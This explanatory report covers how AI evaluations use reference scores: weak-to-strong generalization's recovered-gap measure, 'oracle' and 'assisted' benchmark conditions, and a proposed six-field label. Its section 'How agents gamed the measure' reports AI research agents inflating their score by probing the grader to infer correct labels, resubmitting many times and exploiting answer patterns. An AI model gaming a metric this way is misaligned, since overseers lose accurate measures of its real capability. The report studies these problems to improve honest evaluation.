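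In one of their methods, Burns and colleagues first trained the strong model on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels. This would also help a model that later learned from correct labels, so they gave the ceiling model the same extra training to keep the ceiling comparable. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the original ceiling 80%. The student has recovered 0.50 of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. If the extra training raises the ceiling to 84%, the fraction falls to 0.42. In the real experiment, the method still recovered 10 to 20 points more of the gap after this adjustment.

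They also measured how much it would help to use the correct labels to decide when to stop training. On the language datasets, this added 15 points to the recovered gap compared with training to the end, and 10 points compared with using the weak labels to decide when to stop. They called this "cheating" and did not count it as a valid method. However, they checked results against correct labels many times while developing their methods, though they kept their largest model and about half of the language datasets out of that process.

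The open-model research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with smaller models and found a positive result on 21 of 25 datasets. It excluded the other four because the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, which left almost no gap to divide by. One of its graphs cuts off some extremely low values. EleutherAI scored models by how well they ranked positive examples above negative ones, whereas Burns and colleagues used accuracy, so their fractions are not directly comparable.

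### Later uses and alternatives

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the measure unchanged. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies it where the supervisor labels unfamiliar kinds of data, and reports some negative values. As long as the ceiling is above the supervisor, a negative value means that the student did worse than its supervisor, which is a real finding that clipping would remove.

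When the training and test data differ, there are two possible ceilings. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences. It compares each student with a strong model trained on correct labels from the test domain, then splits the shortfall in two:

total shortfall = (test-domain ceiling − training-domain ceiling) + (training-domain ceiling − student).

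Both ceilings are scores on the test domain, but the training-domain ceiling comes from a model trained on correct labels in the student's training domain. The first bracket is the loss in score from moving to a new domain, and the second is the loss from learning from weak labels. The second was 1.15 points for ordinary weak-to-strong training and 0.23 points for ANCHOR. Much of ANCHOR's remaining shortfall came from the change of domain, which affects even a model trained on correct labels. Because both brackets are differences, they also stay defined when the gap is small.

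*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a comparison that needs no ceiling. It divides the error of a strong model trained on a limited set of correct labels by the error of the weak-to-strong student, counting only error beyond the unavoidable minimum. If the result is below 1, which can happen even when the student recovers 80% of the gap, the developer would do better to train the strong model directly on the correct labels than to use the weak supervisor.

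### How agents gamed the measure

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents at Anthropic. The task was to train a 4-billion-parameter model to predict which chat responses people prefer, using labels from a half-billion-parameter model. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000.

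The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received the recovered gap each time. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest. Some worked out correct labels by changing a prediction and seeing how the score changed. On a mathematics task, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, and on a coding task they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Running the programs gives correct labels without using either the weak supervisor or the strong model's knowledge, so a high score obtained this way doesn't show whether the weak supervisor can teach the strong model.

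Wen and colleagues say that none of them had predicted these tricks, and that limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours. Testing on a different kind of data did not expose all of the tricks, because some of the patterns the agents exploited in mathematics and coding also held in the new data.

The 97% probably overestimates what the method would achieve on fresh data, because the test set had in effect become a validation set. Another high-scoring method, which recovered 93%, combined 16 trained copies of the strong model. If the ceiling came from a single copy, part of that gain would be due to averaging. Results on other tasks are better evidence of real progress. The agents' best method also worked on the mathematics and coding data, while another worked only on the mathematics data. When the researchers tried one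 of the top methods on a production-scale Claude model, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

In a separate project, Anthropic used perfect performance as the reference. Its automated researcher closed between 26% and 96% of the "safety gap" for ten kinds of misbehaviour. When the reference is a perfect score, the recovered fraction is the share of failures that a method removed, and nobody has to train a ceiling model. But a perfect score may not be attainable, especially with an imperfect grader.

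### When nobody can supply the correct labels

The strong ceiling is what one training method extracted from the strong model with one set of labels. Burns and colleagues describe it intuitively as "everything the strong model knows", but their own extra training step raised it, so the original ceiling cannot have been everything the model knew.

The "correct" labels for the chat preferences are people's choices. A student that recovers the whole gap predicts those choices as well as a model trained on them directly. That is useful while people can judge the responses. But the research is meant to prepare for systems whose work people can't reliably judge, and there a student measured against the same ceiling would score higher for agreeing with people's mistakes.

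On such tasks, testers can't calculate any part of the formula, because the student's and supervisor's scores also depend on correct labels. Suppose volunteers in Tarnbeck guess the dates of undated letters, and a model trained on their guesses seems to do better than they do. Testers can measure how much of the gap the model recovered if a historian can establish the dates from other records. Otherwise, they can see that the model disagrees with the volunteers, but not which is right.

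Researchers can therefore measure the recovered gap only in tests where somebody knows the answers. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why these tests may be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy a human supervisor's errors more readily than today's models copy a small model's. The strong models had also probably seen people do similar tasks in their training data, which would make the ability easier to bring out. To test the second concern, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier to supervise a vision model that had never seen labelled images. The vision model still did much better than its supervisor. This is encouraging, but image classification is also a task that people do well.

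EleutherAI concludes that developers would still have to verify that a model has generalised as intended, using a source of truth more reliable than ordinary human supervision. For some examples, they might get reliable answers through slow expert investigation or by waiting to see whether a prediction comes true. With enough of these examples, they could make the comparison in *Discrepancies are Virtue* by training a copy of the strong model on some and comparing it with the weak-to-strong student on the rest. This would show which model to use on tasks like those they had checked, even if nobody knew how far either was from the ceiling.

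## How should these conditions be labelled and reported?

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues tested models on the 2,294 issues in SWE-bench. The best-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 4.80% of them when given the files that the developers' patch had edited, and 1.96% when a standard keyword search, BM25, chose the files. Jimenez and colleagues call the first setting "oracle" retrieval, in quotation marks, and warn that the edited files may leave out code that a model needs.

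Claude 2's score rose from 4.80% to 5.9% when Jimenez and colleagues cut the same files down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side, so 4.80% was not a ceiling even for that model. The 1.96% was not quite a score that a developer could count on in deployment, because the researchers tried up to three limits on the length of the retrieved material and reported each model's best result. Claude 2 scored 1.96% with 13,000 tokens, 1.87% with 27,000 and 1.22% with 50,000. A developer who had chosen 50,000 tokens in advance would have scored over a third lower than the reported result.

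Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) renamed the file-supplied setting "assisted" and the search setting "unassisted". The company's coding agent, Devin, resolved 79 of 570 randomly chosen issues (13.86%). Devin received no list of files, which makes its task more like the unassisted one. But it could browse the whole project, run code and revise its work for up to 45 minutes, while the earlier models wrote a patch from whatever files they received.

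Cognition explained that neither setting was strictly comparable with Devin's, and it plotted the higher, assisted scores as the baselines. This was reasonable because it made Devin's lead look smaller. However, the assisted model was told where to edit but could not test its work, so a reader who took "assisted" to mean the best possible performance would wrongly conclude that Devin had beaten an upper limit.

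Coding agents now find the files themselves and solve nearly all the tasks in the successor benchmark. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% on September 1, 2026, using only a command line, and Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated. This version has 500 human-checked tasks, so the score is not directly comparable with the 4.80%. The score also needs some caution because OpenAI's engineers found serious problems in 82 of those tasks. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82, and some of those passes may reflect memory of the projects.

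### Tracks, run types and careful wording

Some benchmarks rank systems separately according to the help they receive. In BioASQ, a yearly competition in biomedical question answering, systems search for relevant documents and passages in phase A and answer questions using expert-selected ones in phase B. In 2024, BioASQ added phase A+, in which systems answer before the organisers release the gold material. The rankings are fair because systems given gold passages don't compete against systems that had to search, but the phase B scores still aren't upper bounds.

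The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992, divides entries into automatic and manual runs. A run is manual if a person intervened, for example by rewriting a query after looking at the results. These labels show whether a person was involved, not whether the run used the answer key. A librarian could rewrite queries in real use, so a manual run may be deployable, though slower and more expensive. A program that read the answer key without human help would need a different label.

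Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, has unguided and subtask-guided scores. With guidance, the agent works through a series of intermediate questions leading to the solution. The names distinguish the two scores, but "guided" doesn't specify how much the questions reveal. A question about which file contains the flaw would help far more than one about what type of file it is.

"Assisted" has the same weakness. *Re2Math* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a very different kind of help from Cognition's. The benchmark stops a research proof just before a step for which the author cited another work, and the model must find a published theorem that justifies the step. The model sees only the context in the Raw track, while in the Assisted track it also receives a short description of what the missing theorem has to do, without names or titles. A mathematician might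 well be able to provide such a description, so this help could often be available in real use.

Lyu and colleagues also ran a condition in which the model receives the paper that the author cited. They call its score an "upper-bound-style diagnostic" and say that it is "not a strict upper bound", because a system may find a suitable theorem elsewhere. Their results support this caution. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to search, 13 of its 14 successes came from papers that the author had not cited. Grok 4 succeeded on 3.5% of the items by searching but on only 2.7% with the cited paper.

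The wording is more careful than the results table, which compares scores on different sets of items. The researchers could obtain the cited paper for only 67 to 74 of the 200 items, depending on the model, and the reference scores cover only those. The table subtracts the search score on all 200 items, which gives Claude a gain of 5.7 points (12.7% against 7.0%), and it prints the 12.7% in bold. If at most one of Claude's 14 successes with search was among its 71 items with a cited paper, it gained more than ten points on those items, but if all 14 were, it did seven points worse with the cited paper. Lyu and colleagues warn that the comparison does not use the same items, but readers who look only at the column of differences will miss this.

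### An audit of twelve publications

An appendix by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a survey of reporting practice. It covers twelve publications from 2014 to 2025, most of which deal with choosing algorithms or ways of encoding a problem, while some compare models on tables of data. For each one, it lists the oracle-style score and what can and cannot be concluded from it.

Many of the twelve papers explicitly present the reference score as a bound, or study the gap between it and a trained selector. For example, a 2014 paper on the solver system Proteus reports several virtual-best scores in the same table as the working system's score, so readers can see the difference. The audit does not claim that any of the twelve confuses a reference score with the score of a deployable system.

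The most doubtful case is a 2025 comparison of 20 models on 111 datasets. It determines which family of models wins on a dataset by comparing the best member of each family, but it gives no method for picking that member on a new dataset, so someone who chose the winning family could still pick the wrong model from it. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an omission rather than a misuse because the comparison is not presented as a selection system.

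Zhang and colleagues chose these publications as representative examples to show that oracle-style scores are widespread. They did not sample at random, so the frequency of mislabelling is still unknown. However, *L-RAG* and Thought-Retriever both wrongly described gold material as a theoretical upper bound.

Even a correctly labelled reference score may not show which of two systems is better. Zhang and colleagues work out what can be concluded when a two-step system's score credits it with the best algorithm in the family it chose. In use, the system might pick any member of that family, so its real score lies somewhere between those of the best and worst members. On PROTEUS-2014, the two-step system led a simpler one by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average distance between best and worst was about 0.75. The real lead could therefore be anywhere from

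0.33 − 0.75 = −0.42 to 0.33.

The range included zero in all 15 of the paper's comparisons, so the reference scores alone never established a winner. Readers needed the score of a complete system, so a better caption would not have helped.

The paper's nine-item checklist includes reporting the two scores side by side, giving a confidence interval on the gap, describing any oracle, stating what information is available to the selector, and using a common set of problems for each comparison. The checklist is for two-step algorithm selection, but these items would suit most reference conditions.

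### What general guidance covers

Broader guidance on benchmarks deals with related problems. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) offers a checklist for agent benchmarks, based partly on faults in earlier benchmarks.

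In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends sharing evaluation details, considering item-level results as well as totals, and qualifying claims. The Princeton researchers want those qualifications to cover repeated runs, since one successful run may be luck.

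*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. It recommends grading all outputs in the same way but allows prompts to differ between models when the aim is to find each model's best performance. It does not cover how to interpret results.

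The Network also uses "upper bound" in a way that could confuse readers of reference scores, when it describes an evaluator who adjusts prompts over successive runs to measure "the upper bound of a model's capability". The best score found this way is a lower bound on what the model can do, because an untried prompt might work better.

A benchmark could follow all of these recommendations and still rank a reference score first. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give a more specific rule for domain generalization, asking researchers to disclose when results were selected on the test domain.

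### A label with six fields

The label below is this report's synthesis of these practices, not an existing standard. The table shows it filled in for two SWE-bench conditions. The first is Claude 2's file-supplied score. The second is an extra experiment in which Cognition gave Devin the tests that would decide whether its patch passed, and Devin resolved 23 of 100 issues.

| Field | Claude 2 with the edited files | Devin with the final tests |
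|---|---|---|
| What the key supplies | The files that the developers' patch edited | The tests that grade the patch |
| Could real use supply it? | Only if the user knows where the change belongs | Yes, if the user writes the tests first |
| Which systems the score bounds | None (shortened files gave 5.9%) | None established |
| What was held fixed | Same model, issues and grader as with BM25, but different files and input length | Same agent and grader as in the main result, but a different number of issues |
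| Number of samples | 2,294 issues, one patch each | 100 issues, one run each |
| Intended purpose | To show how much poor search costs | To show how the agent works towards a given test |

The entry for what the answer key supplies should name the material. "With the edited files" is only three words longer than "assisted", which could also refer to a hint about a missing theorem.

The same help may be available in real use, depending on the user. Cognition considers Devin's 23% incomparable with other SWE-bench results, but points out that engineers often write a test first and then the code to pass it. Giving the agent the tests is close to ordinary work for those engineers, but unrealistic for someone who has only a bug report. One of Devin's tests required the exact wording of an error message, which an agent could hardly have guessed without the test.

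For most gold-evidence conditions, the entry under "which systems the score bounds" should be "none". A paper that claims a bound should precisely describe the class of systems it covers, for example "any selector that passes three of these ten passages to this reader". Calling a score "the upper bound for retrieval" leaves out the reader, the number of passages and the collection.

The entry for what was held fixed will often be the longest. For agents, it has to include the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and take several steps. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the choice of scaffold affects SWE-bench Verified scores more than anything else in the set-up. On the Vals AI leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 82.6% with a minimal scaffold and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. If a reference condition used one of those scaffolds and a deployable system used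 the other, the comparison could understate or exaggerate the effect of the gold material by about six points.

A model's training can also favour one of the conditions. Jimenez and colleagues trained two SWE-Llama models on prompts that contained the gold files. The larger one resolved 4.00% of the test issues with gold files and 0.70% with files retrieved by BM25, a much steeper relative fall than Claude 2's. The researchers suspect that SWE-Llama learned to edit every file in its prompt, while a search returns many files that need no change. The fall therefore probably reflects this mismatch with its training as well as the quality of the search.

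Reports should state the number of items, the number of attempts at each, and how the attempts determine the score. "Three attempts" could mean an average over three runs or credit for any success among them. Readers need the number of items to judge how precise the result is. Devin's 23% comes from 100 issues, so its 95% margin of error is about eight points either way.

Stating a condition's purpose helps readers avoid using its score in ways the score doesn't support. For example, a file-supplied score can help locate failures even though it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

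### A misleading table and a corrected one

Suppose testers use three models and an ordinary search system to answer 500 questions from the Tarnbeck archive. They also build a router that chooses a model for each question. All the figures below are invented.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Oracle | **84%** |
| Oracle router | 79% |
| Our router | 63% |
| Model B + search | 61% |
| Model B | 22% |

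The bold figure belongs to a condition that nobody could deploy, and the router appears to come third. "Oracle" means giving Model B the gold paragraph for the 84% score, but counting a question as correct if any of the three models gets it right for the 79% score. The order also suggests that perfect evidence is worth more than perfect routing, which these scores can't show because the 84% is for one model with better evidence and the 79% is for three models with ordinary search.

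The corrected version ranks only the deployable systems:

| Deployable system | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Router choosing among models A, B and C, with search | **63%** |
| Model B with search | 61% |
| Model B, question only | 22% |

The reference conditions go in a separate table, unranked and without bold type:

| Reference condition | Score | Deployable version | Its score | Systems bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
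| Model B with the gold paragraph | 84% | Model B with search | 61% | None |
| At least one of models A, B and C correct, with search | 79% | Router | 63% | Any system that returns one of the three recorded responses |

Each reference score now appears beside the system it helps to interpret. Model B scores 23 points higher with gold evidence, which suggests that search causes many of its failures. The router's 16-point shortfall from the any-correct score is harder to interpret because that score includes lucky successes that no router could have predicted.

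Putting the router's result in bold could still mislead readers. The router leads Model B by ten questions out of 500, which would be less than one standard error if the two results were independent. A confidence interval for the difference would be more informative.

Testers also need to specify which deployable version they compare with the reference, because there may be several. On PROTEUS-2014, Zhang and colleagues found a gap between the reference and deployable scores of 0.13 to 0.14 with six kinds of trained selector, and 0.26 with a simple rule that always picks the same algorithm from a family. Testers could therefore roughly double the gap they report by using the simple rule instead of a trained selector.

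### Three captions rewritten

Two of the original captions below are quotations from published papers. The third is an invented example of a common style, and its rewritten version uses Shihab and colleagues' results for eight small models on MMLU.

| Original caption | Rewritten caption |
|---|---|
| "We compare models against each other using the BM25 and oracle retrieval settings" | Issues resolved with files chosen by BM25, and with the files that the developers' patch edited. BM25 scores are the best of up to three input lengths. The file-supplied scores are reference results, not upper bounds. GPT-4 attempted a 25% sample. |
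| "Oracle values are upper-bound-style diagnostics from the completed oracle runs" | Success rate when the model received the paper that the author cited, for the 67 to 74 items where that paper was available. Search scores cover all 200 items, so the difference is not the effect of supplying the paper. Other papers may also be correct. |
| "Oracle router: upper bound on routing performance" | Share of questions that at least one of eight models answered correctly, with one answer each (91.3%). This bounds any system that returns one of those eight answers. The best router scored 63.0% and the best single model 60.7%. Eight random guessers would reach 90%. |

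The rewritten captions are longer, but most of the extra words are there to prevent a specific misreading. For example, a reader who saw the number of items in the *Re2Math* caption would not treat Claude's 5.7 points as a measured gain.

### Do specialists need this?

A specialist could object that everyone in the field already knows what "oracle" means. Zhang and colleagues' audit somewhat supports this, since it found no confusion in the twelve publications. In algorithm selection, "virtual best solver" has a precise definition, and spelling it out in every caption would waste space.

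But people can know what a condition supplies and still misjudge what its score bounds, as Feng and colleagues did when they mistook the score of an oracle they had built for an upper bound. The word "oracle" also means different things in different fields, and even within research on routing.

Many readers of evaluation reports are not AI specialists. NIST includes procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the people who use these reports. These readers may mistake a row called "Oracle" at the top of a table for a product, especially since a large software company has the same name.

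A short label such as "with the edited files" can go in the table, and the six fields can go once in a note or an appendix. Specialists would lose nothing, and a label in the table is more likely than a caption to stay with the number when somebody copies it.

Scores often lose their context when they are repeated. The abstract of the SWE-bench paper says that Claude 2 scored 4.8% with an oracle retriever. Anyone who repeats only the number credits Claude 2 with almost two and a half times what it scored when a search chose the files. *The Capability Frontier* has a similar problem because it gives the 82% in its title but warns in the text that the frontier is not a deployment strategy.
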